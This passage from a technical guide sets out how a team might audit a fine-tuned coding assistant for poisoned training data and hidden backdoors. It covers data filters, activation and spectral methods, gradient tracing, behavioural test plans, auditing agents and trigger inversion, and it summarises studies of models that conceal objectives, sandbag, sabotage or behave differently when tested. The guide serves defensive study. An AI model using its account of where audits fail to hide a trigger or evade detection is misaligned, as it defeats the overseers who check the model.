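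The source records help too, because an attacker will often have access to only one source. If all 250 planted pairs are among the contractor's 40,000, a perfect reader who takes 1,000 pairs from that source alone has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. Taking 200 from each of the five sources lowers the chance to 71%. If the planted pairs are in the public question-and-answer dataset instead, taking 200 from each source gives only a 34% chance, because that dataset is three times as large. It makes sense for the team to read most from the sources it trusts least and little from its own reviewed code.

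One confirmed example is worth a great deal, since the team can then search all 300,000 pairs for whatever is unusual about it.

### Counting repeated and unusual phrases

A program can check every pair instead of a sample. The simplest method is to look for duplicates. The hashes in the inventory already reveal exact copies. To find near-copies, the program splits each pair into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and flags pairs that share many runs. This catches planted examples only if they came from a common template, and it also flags a lot of harmless boilerplate.

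The next program counts words and short phrases and compares the counts with those in a reference set, which should be ordinary data of the same kind from somewhere else. After adjusting for the size of the two sets, it calculates for each phrase

ratio = count in the suspect data ÷ count in the reference set

If an invented word appears in 250 of the team's pairs and never in the reference set, the program treats the zero as a one, so the ratio is 250. "SELECT", a common database command, might appear in 60,000 of the team's pairs and 55,000 in the reference set, a ratio of 1.1. The program flags pairs that contain phrases with high ratios. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off of such a filter so that it flagged 5% of a separate, ordinary dataset. At that rate the team would have 15,000 pairs to look at, so it should start with those that have the highest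 ratios.

The method works only if the planted examples share a string that is rare elsewhere. The name of a newly released software library can score as high as a trigger. Implicit triggers won't stand out, and neither will a trigger string if the reference set contains the same poisoned web pages.

In code, a trigger can be a statement that never runs, known as dead code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) concluded in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* that having a compiler delete dead code before training wouldn't be enough, because even industrial compilers fail to recognise some fairly simple cases.

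### Review by a language model

A language model can read all 300,000 pairs and judge their meaning as well as their wording. In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the reviewing model first reads 1,000 examples and lists suspicious themes. It then checks every example against the list and removes those that match.

The first step has the same weakness as having people review a sample. With 250 planted pairs in 300,000, there is a 43% chance that the 1,000 examples include none of them, and then the list may not include the relevant theme. The team could instead have the model classify each pair separately. This covers the whole dataset, but a model that processes one pair at a time can't detect that 250 of them share an odd feature. Both versions work only if the harm is visible in the text.

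Draganov and colleagues ran the word-frequency filter and the basic language-model review on a control dataset in which the planted examples contained an overt trigger word. Both filters flagged every planted example. The word filter flagged none of the other examples, while the language model flagged 6% of them, though the ones it flagged contained objectionable material of their own. On a clean dataset, the word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the language model flagged 7.8%. At those rates, the filters would flag about 10,800 and 23,400 pairs in the team's data, so the team would need a plan for checking or discarding that many.

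These filters take little compute, so there is little reason to skip them. But Draganov and colleagues also found that some poisoning survives every data-level defence they tested. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned.

A team training a coding assistant can also use a static analyser, a program that searches source code for known kinds of vulnerability without running it. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested an analyser called Semgrep on Python training data in which some answers were insecure but the requests contained no explicit trigger. Semgrep missed some of the insecure answers and flagged some secure ones. The team should probably use an analyser anyway. Dropping a vulnerable answer that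 nobody planted loses very little, because the team doesn't want the assistant to learn from that answer either.

### Clustering the model's activations

The remaining screening methods use a model already trained on the suspect data. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A poisoned classifier may give a triggered example and an ordinary example the same label based on different features, and the activations may show this difference.

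Chen, Carvalho and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They train a classifier on the untrusted data, run every training example through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, they compress the activations of its examples to a few dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method put over 99% of the poisoned examples in a different group from the clean ones.

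Because k-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, someone still has to decide whether either is poisoned. The most direct check is to retrain without the suspect group and see how the new model classifies it. If the new model mostly assigns those examples to a different label, they were probably mislabelled on purpose. A check that needs less computation is to compare the groups' sizes, because clean examples tended to split about evenly, while poisoned examples formed a small group of their own. Chen and colleagues also used the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. They suggest treating a label as suspicious if its score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

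It isn't obvious how to apply this to a coding assistant, whose answers have no labels. The team could sort its pairs by task, but the two groups might then be Python and SQL. If 250 of the 300,000 pairs are planted, they make up less than 0.1% of the data and are unlikely to form one of its two main groups.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which the planted examples stand out instead of a separate group. Their procedure has five steps:

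1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each of the n examples with a given label, save the activations from a late layer as a vector R(x_i). Calculate the mean R̄ of these vectors and subtract it from each.
3. Find v, the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most. In matrix terms, it is the top right singular vector.
4. Give each example the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².
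5. Estimate an upper limit ε on the poisoned share, remove the 1.5ε share of examples with the highest scores, and retrain from scratch.

An example 1 unit from the mean along v scores 1, while one 6 units away scores 36. If planted examples pull the data strongly enough in one direction, v will point roughly that way and the planted examples will score highest.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned images made a model misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. After they removed the outliers and retrained, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

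They also proved a condition under which the method works. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The scores separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The condition therefore requires the distance between the means to be at least √(6/ε) times σ. That is about 11 times σ for a poisoned share of 5%, and about 85 times σ for 250 poisoned examples in 300,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may well work at smaller distances. Still, the required distance grows as the planted share shrinks, and Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the share could be very small.

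Step 5 is also awkward because the team doesn't know ε. If it assumes 250 planted pairs, it removes 375. If there are actually 1,000, at least 625 remain, which may be enough for a backdoor.

### SPECTRE

The direction in which the data vary most may have nothing to do with poisoning. In the team's data, it could be the difference between short and long answers. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10 started to work at about 64 poisoned images, but spectral signatures became reliable only well above 256. Between those numbers, the method strengthened the backdoor because it removed clean images and kept poisoned ones.

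SPECTRE first reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions. It then estimates the mean and covariance (how the dimensions vary together) of the clean examples, using statistical methods that a few outliers can't distort much. It uses these estimates to rescale the data so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Ordinary variation, such as answer length, then no longer dominates, and a small planted group is more likely to stand out.

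The last step is a new outlier score. With h̃_i for the whitened vector of example i and Σ̃ for the covariance of all the whitened vectors, the score is

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here I is the identity matrix, Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. A larger α gives more weight to the directions with the most variation. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score approaches one that uses only the top direction. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In one test with 250 poisoned images, filtering by the top direction alone left 97, weighting all directions equally left 69, and using α = 4 left 30.

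SPECTRE found poisoned images that the older method missed, but it still needs an estimate of ε. Its guarantee also holds only if the clean vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and vectors from a mixture of five sources of code and text may not be even approximately Gaussian.

### Evidence from code models

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the original spectral method didn't work on code, and got better results by scoring examples along several top directions instead of one. The results also depended heavily on which vectors represented the examples. Simple word counts didn't separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones at all. The output of the model's encoder (the part that processes the input) separated them clearly for one type of model but not for another. With several directions and well-chosen vectors, they found almost all the poisoned examples, in experiments where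 typically several per cent of the examples were poisoned.

Later work is less encouraging. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that the adapted method was ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) finds that the usual settings are often a poor choice. It proposes a measure that estimates how well a setting works without retraining the model, so trying several would at least take less computation. Improta tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on three code generators whose poisoned training data had no explicit trigger, and neither method could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

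For the coding assistant, a high outlier score is a good reason to read a pair, but a low score is very little evidence that the pair is clean, particularly if planted examples may make up less than 0.1% of the data.

### Tracing a bad output back to the data

If the assistant has already produced something suspicious, the team can work backwards from that output. Training changes a model's weights a little at a time, and the gradient of an example describes the change that training on it would make. Two examples with similar gradients push the model in similar directions. If g_bad is the gradient of the bad output and g_i that of training example i, the simplest estimate of the example's influence is

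s_i = g_bad · g_i

Older methods, called influence functions, also correct for the curvature of the training loss, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly for a large language model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the correction because it only needs to rank examples. It also compresses the gradients heavily and uses only the last four blocks of layers. With these changes, it processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, so 300,000 pairs of similar length would take about 20 minutes.

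They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores above a random secure one, which would be 0.5 by chance. It was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

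Even at the higher ROC-AUC of 0.865, the team would have a lot to read, because the average planted example ranks below 13.5% of the clean ones, or about 40,000 pairs. At 0.604, it ranks below almost 120,000. The top of the list may still contain several planted pairs, and a few could be enough to identify their source. Reddy and colleagues also found that the gradients of one model's responses don't always carry over to another model, so the team should use the assistant itself rather than a substitute.

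In another experiment, the researchers removed the 20% of a large public fine-tuning dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the remaining data resisted an automated attack on their refusals better than models trained on data filtered by a language model. This supports using gradients alongside text review, though the experiment tested general safety, not hidden triggers.

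The main difficulty is that tracing starts from a bad output, and a backdoor may not produce one until somebody supplies the trigger. Tracing is therefore most useful after a behavioural test or an incident has revealed one. The training examples it identifies can also help with unlearning the backdoor later.

### Leaving out one source at a time

The team can also test whole sources instead of searching for individual examples. It trains one small model on all five sources and then five more, each with one source left out, and gives all six the same behavioural tests. If an odd behaviour appears in every model except the one trained without the contractor's pairs, those pairs are the likely cause. Testing every non-empty combination of the five sources would take 2⁵ − 1 = 31 training runs. Random variation between runs can look like the effect of a source, so each run is worth repeating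 two or three times.

This works only if the tests bring out the behaviour and the small models learn the same things from the data as the full-sized assistant would. It also fails if two sources each contain enough planted examples to create the backdoor, because removing either one leaves the other. Leaving out two sources at a time would solve this but take ten more runs.

Training a model on each source alone and approving the sources whose models behave well is unsafe, because a backdoor may appear only when a source is combined with other data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 5,000 examples that contained only lists of numbers but carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, with the user name "Michael" as the trigger. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists of numbers with other names or none, the model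 answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other prompts they tried. Longer training on the 5,000 examples alone didn't have this effect.

Their explanation is that the planted examples are ambiguous on their own. The name and the task always occur together, so the model can attach the hidden tendency to the task of listing numbers, and it then has no reason to speak German in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name show that the task isn't the cause, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

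L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. At the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 with 5,000 planted examples alone and rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples added. The formula doesn't cover every case, since another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour without any clean data once there were about 50,000 planted examples.

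The same thing happened with more worrying behaviour. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on examples of cheating at tasks under a particular system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When those examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean answers to similar tasks, the rate under that prompt was 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary system prompt stayed close to the original model's. Less similar clean data had less effect, with a rate of 9.7% for general instructions and 6.0% for mathematics problems.

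All the team's sources consist of programming questions and answers, and the effect was strongest when the data was closely matched in this way. The contractor's 40,000 pairs could pass every test alone and still create a backdoor when combined with the other 260,000. The model trained on all five sources is therefore the most important of the six, and the team should test it even if each source has passed separately.

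The effect can also mislead the team about which source is responsible. If only one other source supplies the clean contrast, leaving that source out also makes the backdoor fade, so a harmless dataset looks like the cause. This is less likely with four similar sources besides the contractor's, but the team should still read samples from a suspect source before blaming its supplier.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that marks where an example came from, such as a supplier's own template, before mixing the sources. This takes little effort, but they haven't tested it as a defence. When they deleted the names from all their number examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, but they already knew which feature to delete, and a team looking for an unknown backdoor won't. Their language-model experiments used only two small models,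 almost always with adapters, and poisoned data they had built themselves, so it isn't known how often the effect occurs in ordinary mixed datasets.

### What a clean audit entitles the team to say

Suppose the readers, filters and test models turn up nothing. The team could then write something like this in its deployment record:

"We compared all 300,000 pairs with a reference set and found no unexplained recurring phrase. We read 3,600 pairs chosen at random and found none that looked planted. If the data contained 250 or more planted pairs that our readers would recognise, we had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. We also trained small models on all the sources and on all but one, and found no unexplained differences between them in our behavioural tests."

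The words "that our readers would recognise" have to stay because the 95% falls to 26% if readers would recognise only one planted pair in ten, and to close to zero if the poisoning looks entirely ordinary. The record should also state which version of the data the team checked, in case a cleaning script runs after the audit.

The team can't say that the assistant has no backdoor, or even that its fine-tuning data is free of poisoned examples. The audit didn't cover the base model's pretraining data or whatever "public SQL questions" the adapter's author used. A backdoor from either source would still be in the finished assistant, no matter how carefully the team had read its own 300,000 pairs.

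## Testing the model's behaviour under varied conditions

Behavioural tests need only prompts and answers, so the team can use them on the base model and the stranger's adapter, whose training data it can't read. But a backdoored model answers most prompts normally, so running more prompts of the same kind is unlikely to expose the backdoor. The prompts have to differ in ways that could activate it.

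Wang and Mannby (*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt suggested that its output would go to other AI agents. They then gave it 18 coding tasks it hadn't seen, six times each, and changed only the description of the setting. When the prompt described a single assistant, none of the 108 answers contained the expected vulnerability. When it described several agents working together, nearly all did, even if the prompt included a promise that a person would review the code. A team that tested this model only as a single assistant would have missed the backdoor, however many tasks it tried.

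### A plan for the coding assistant

The team collects 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a function that looks up a customer by email address. They vary the context around each task but keep its wording fixed, except when translating it.

| Factor | Neutral value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | None | June 2025; today; January 2028 |
| Language | English | German; Mandarin; Portuguese |
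| User and organisation | None named | The company itself; a large bank; a government ministry |
| System prompt | The one planned for release | None; a single line; instructions for a security reviewer |
| Codebase around the task | A small invented project | The company's main repository; the Linux kernel; a hospital booking system |
| Earlier turns in the conversation | None | 4; 20; 60 |
| Tools | None | Read files; edit files and run tests; query a database and send web requests |
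| Signs of deployment | None | A notice that this is a test; a live customer ticket; a note that another agent will use the output |

The table includes the Linux kernel because of Mada's demonstration in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada added backdoored adapters to five open-weight models. All five then inserted an unwanted line in every fix they made to kernel files, but not in fixes to any other code, including that of other operating systems. Testing on C code from other projects would have missed this. Mada advises testing in the contexts an attacker would most want to target, which for this team means its own repository and its customers' names.

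It is hard to predict whether a value close to the real trigger will activate the backdoor. Wang and Mannby tested their model on five signs of a multi-agent system that were absent from its training data. It wrote vulnerable code 97.6% of the time, but a version trained on fewer kinds of sign did so 18.5% of the time.

The team also needs a way to recognise bad output. Checking that the code works isn't enough, since Mada's models fixed the original bug correctly every time. Wang and Mannby used a separate checker for each task. These checkers found vulnerabilities in 96–100% of the multi-agent answers, while Bandit, a general security analyser, found them in about 67%. A language model can grade answers too, but people should read a sample, including some that the model passed.

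### Neutral conditions and a reference model

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a similar test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. The security firm combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which said who the code was for, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time with no such description and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

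Without the neutral runs, a tester would have seen 27.2% and not known that most of those flaws had nothing to do with Tibet. A reference model helps with a different problem, which is that some settings make a task harder for any model. The team can correct for both by calculating

D = (b_c − b_0) − (r_c − r_0)

Here b_c is the tested model's rate of bad output under condition c, b_0 is its rate under neutral conditions, and r_c and r_0 are the same rates for the reference model. R1's rate rose by 8.2 percentage points. If a reference model's rate had risen from 20% to 22%, D would be 8.2 − 2 = 6.2 points.

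CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each version of the prompt, and a difference of 8.2 points between two groups of that size is only a little over two standard errors. With 121 versions, about six would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code less secure, and that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended the insecure code and suspects a side effect of political training, but a deployer would want to know about it either way.

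For the coding assistant, the natural reference is the base model before fine-tuning. Comparing against it won't reveal a backdoor that the base model already had, so the team should also compare against an unrelated model of similar ability. Unrelated models ordinarily differ more than a model and its base do, so small values of D will be harder to interpret in that second comparison.

### The exact build, in an isolated environment

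Mada's base models never inserted the unwanted line, so a team that tested them before attaching the adapter would have approved a backdoored system. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that a model can also behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. The team should therefore test files whose hashes match the release candidate, with the same tokenizer, template and sampling settings. Running the same prompts on the full-precision model and on the assistant without its adapter takes little extra work and may show where a problem comes from.

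When the assistant has tools, the tests can do damage. Each run should take place in a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the repository, no access to outside networks and no real credentials. Simulated services can answer the database queries and web requests. The team records every call the assistant attempts, including those that fail. The team can also leave a fake access key in a configuration file. If the key appears in an outgoing request, that is strong evidence of a problem.

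The simulation should look like an ordinary deployment. If a backdoor is triggered by signs of real deployment, a server named "test-sandbox-01" may be enough to keep it dormant.

### Covering the combinations

Eight factors with four values each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations per task, or more than 6.5 million for 100 tasks. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer runs. The eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 pairs of values to cover. Each run covers 28 of them, so any plan needs at least 16 runs. A standard design called an orthogonal array covers every pair exactly twice in 32 runs. Software for generating test plans can leave out combinations that make no sense.

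A test plan of 32 runs can miss a trigger that needs three conditions. Suppose the assistant misbehaves only when the request is in German, the code comes from the company's repository and a database tool is available. There are 3,584 possible combinations of three values, and each run covers 56 of them, so the 32 runs cover at most 1,792, or half.

The team would waste effort by applying the same 32 rows to all 100 tasks. If it randomly shuffles the values for each task instead, the plan still covers every pair, and any given combination of three values should appear about 50 times in the 3,200 runs.

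None of this helps with a trigger whose value isn't in the table, such as an arbitrary string. There are far too many five-token strings to try. Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, but there are about a billion strings of even two tokens. It makes sense to try only a short list of obvious candidates, including strings from published backdoors and unexplained phrases from the data audit.

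### How many runs are enough

Suppose the team completes n runs and sees no bad output. If the true rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of approximately

p = 3/n

If 3,000 test runs are all clean, the upper limit on the rate of backdoor behaviour is 0.1%. This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If 1% of real requests will mention a customer whose name is the trigger, and no test mentions that customer, the true rate in use could be ten times the limit.

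The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Five repeats of one prompt are much less informative than five different prompts, because the repeats either all contain the trigger or all lack it. While the team is still searching, it should use most of its runs on new prompts and repeat only the suspicious ones.

To plan a search for a particular kind of trigger, let f be the share of runs that meet its condition, s the attack success rate and d the share of bad outputs that the graders recognise. The chance of catching at least one is

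P = 1 − (1 − f·s·d)ⁿ

If the trigger condition occurs in 1 run in 500 and the backdoor then succeeds 90% of the time, testers need about 1,660 runs for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once, assuming the graders catch every bad output. If the graders catch only 67% of bad outputs, as Bandit did, testers need about 2,480 runs.

A designed plan makes the listed conditions much more common than 1 in 500. The next table assumes the same 90% success rate, perfect graders and values chosen at random from the team's list.

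| Listed values the trigger needs | Share of runs that contain them | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 52 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 212 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 851 |

The team's 3,200 runs are therefore more than enough to detect a reliable backdoor that needs up to four of the listed values. Weak effects take more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the team would need roughly 400 runs with the condition and 400 without it. Each value appears in 800 runs, which is enough, but each pair of values appears in only 200.

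### Automated auditing agents

A fixed plan covers only the situations its designers listed. An auditing agent is a language model that makes up situations as it goes and follows any leads it finds. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used example. Its auditor model starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to explore, then writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of tool calls. According to Anthropic, it can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A separate judge model then scores the transcript.

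Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes with 181 seed instructions, which mostly concern general misconduct, such as deceiving users. A team looking for backdoors should therefore write its own seeds, using its table of factors. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May.

Auditors also use simpler techniques, such as asking the model whether it has a hidden rule. They can also prefill the start of its answer with words such as "The condition I was trained to look for is" and let the model continue. This can get past a trained denial, but the model may invent the continuation, so the answer is only a lead. Auditors can also have the model write the user's side of a conversation, which may reproduce the kinds of user that appeared in its training data.

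Capable models often recognise a test and behave differently, which is a particular problem if the backdoor's trigger is a sign of real use. Petri 2.0 includes a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the tested model receives them. Together with more realistic seeds, this reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A judge model shown one transcript from an audit and one from real use then mistook the audit for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Dish, an add-on for the latest version of Petri, runs tests with a model's actual system prompt and surrounding software, both of which the coding assistant's team already has.

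The auditor's instructions can affect the results as much as the model does. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to score cheating on impossible coding tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditor and tested model, supplying a codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. For another, supplying records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised it from 1.7 to 6.1, and most of this effect remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract. The team should therefore pilot its settings, then keep them the same for the assistant and the reference model.

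### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, one group builds a model with a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used for its training, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams investigated without knowing what to look for. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The behaviour appeared in many ordinary conversations, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would be harder to find.

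Automated agents can play such games many times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent investigate each one. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 30.9% when it also had transcripts from Petri's standard seeds. Success rose to 51.6% when a second model wrote many varied prefilled answers for the agent, and to 58.0% when that model supplied raw text for the tested model to continue.

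Some of the behaviours appeared only under certain conditions. For example, one model gave only praise to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When it had the model write users' messages, the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Success also depended on how the model was trained. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Other models learned from documents describing the behaviour and received the same training against confessing, but the agent still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on them when it could give them raw text to continue. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour,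 so these results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested models whose behaviour was closer to a true backdoor. The models encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only if the user already showed certain extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Direct questions, prefilled answers and three similar techniques never revealed it unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best detection rate was 17%. Audits with Petri couldn't reliably distinguish these models from clean ones either. Each technique was tested on only 30 answers per model, so one that never revealed the behaviour could still have a true detection rate of nearly 10%, but the results were consistent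 across three model sizes. Draganov and colleagues' audits of poisoned models also did worse when the behaviour had a trigger.

False alarms are just as much of a problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), some models deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models and classified only one correctly. They flagged all three harmless models, partly because the opposing team had given them odd but innocent habits, such as using double negatives.

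*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Three of the five models tested sabotaged Anthropic's internal work and made no special effort to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts hid the evidence. The coding assistant's team should therefore sort its own transcripts by score and read the worst ones, even if the average looks normal.

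What the team asks its auditor also matters. When Wang and Mannby asked one whether their backdoored model had a hidden rule, it said yes in all ten runs, but it also said yes in nine of ten runs on a clean model. When asked to name the condition that triggered the rule, it named the multi-agent setting, which was the real trigger, in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. This was an easy case, because the sample of answers covered both settings and the backdoor almost always worked. Still, a named condition is more useful than a general suspicion because the team can test it.

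### Confirming a suspicious result

Suppose the assistant writes a query with an injection flaw in a run that had a 2028 date, a request in German, the company's repository and a database tool. The team first repeats the prompt 20 times with new random seeds. If the flaw keeps appearing, it removes one condition at a time. The results might look like this:

| Conditions | Flawed answers out of 20 |
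|---|---|
| All four | 18 |
| Without the date | 17 |
| In English | 19 |
| With a different repository | 0 |
| Without the database tool | 1 |

The repository and the tool both seem necessary, while the date and language seem irrelevant. The team then adds only the repository and the tool to an otherwise neutral prompt. This guards against missing a case where either of two conditions is enough, so removing just one changes nothing.

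Tests also need to control for wording. Wang and Mannby filled a prompt with multi-agent jargon but made clear that the model was working alone. The model wrote no vulnerable code, which ruled out the vocabulary as the trigger.

A prompt can reliably change a model's behaviour without being the backdoor's trigger. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three backdoored models as a puzzle, along with an easier warm-up model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that adding "Current year: 2025." to the system prompt made one of them check passwords in plain text instead of as hashes. This looked like the date trigger in Sleeper Agents, but "Hello." had the same effect, changing the year to 2026 did not, and removing the colon made the effect disappear. The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn in letters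 and dots. Three people found it, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two main models. The password result was a false lead for puzzle solvers, but it would be a serious defect for a company about to deploy the model, whether or not anyone had planted it.

The same investigator found that certain requests, written in the format of a tool call, made a second model reply in that format. The strongest example had the same effect on the first model, which made the finding less promising. The coding assistant's team should likewise run every suspicious prompt on its reference models before drawing conclusions.

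It helps to decide in advance what will count as confirmation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) preregistered two requirements. The behaviour had to appear in more than 50% of answers to trigger prompts, and the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the difference from a reference model had to exceed 20 percentage points. All 13 AuditBench models it screened had a documented hidden behaviour, but only seven met both requirements. R1's 8.2-point increase would also have failed. A team worried about subtle flaws needs a lower threshold and more runs, preferably on tasks other than those that raised the suspicion.

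Once the team has confirmed the condition, it runs the same prompts on the assistant without the adapter and on the base model. If the flaw disappears when the adapter is detached, the team can release the assistant without the adapter. If the base model writes the same flawed query, removing the adapter and cleaning the 300,000 pairs won't fix the flaw.

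## Recovering an unknown trigger from the model

Behavioural tests are unlikely to expose a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string. Trigger inversion uses the trained model to guide the search for the trigger. If it finds an input that sets off hidden behaviour, the team can confirm the result in the same way as any other suspicious finding.

### Neural Cleanse and image classifiers

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It looks for the shortcut a backdoor creates, a small change that makes the classifier give every picture the same label. Getting a clean classifier to label every picture "speed limit" takes large changes to the pictures. If an attacker has trained the classifier to give that label whenever a small yellow square appears, changing a few pixels is enough.

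For each label y, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m, which sets how strongly to change each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. Over a set of clean pictures x, it minimises the average of

loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y) + λ·|m|

Here f is the classifier, |m| is the total size of the change, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small changes. The loss is low when f assigns the label y to the altered pictures.

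Neural Cleanse then compares the size of the change each label needs. Suppose nine of ten labels need changes equivalent to between 84 and 114 pixels, and the tenth needs only 15. The method divides each size's distance from the median by an estimate of the usual spread, and flags a label if its size is below the median and the result is above 2. The tenth label would score about 7, so it is probably the attacker's target, and the pattern found for it may resemble the trigger.

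*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such comparisons fail. The shortcut in a lightly poisoned model may be too weak to stand out, and a label with very distinctive natural features may stand out even in a clean model.

### Why language models are harder to search

Neural Cleanse has to search for a trigger for each possible target output. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but a language model can produce any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a backdoor that makes a model praise a politician in a seven-token sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible targets of that length. There are also too many possible triggers. Li and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows over 3 quadrillion triggers of three tokens.

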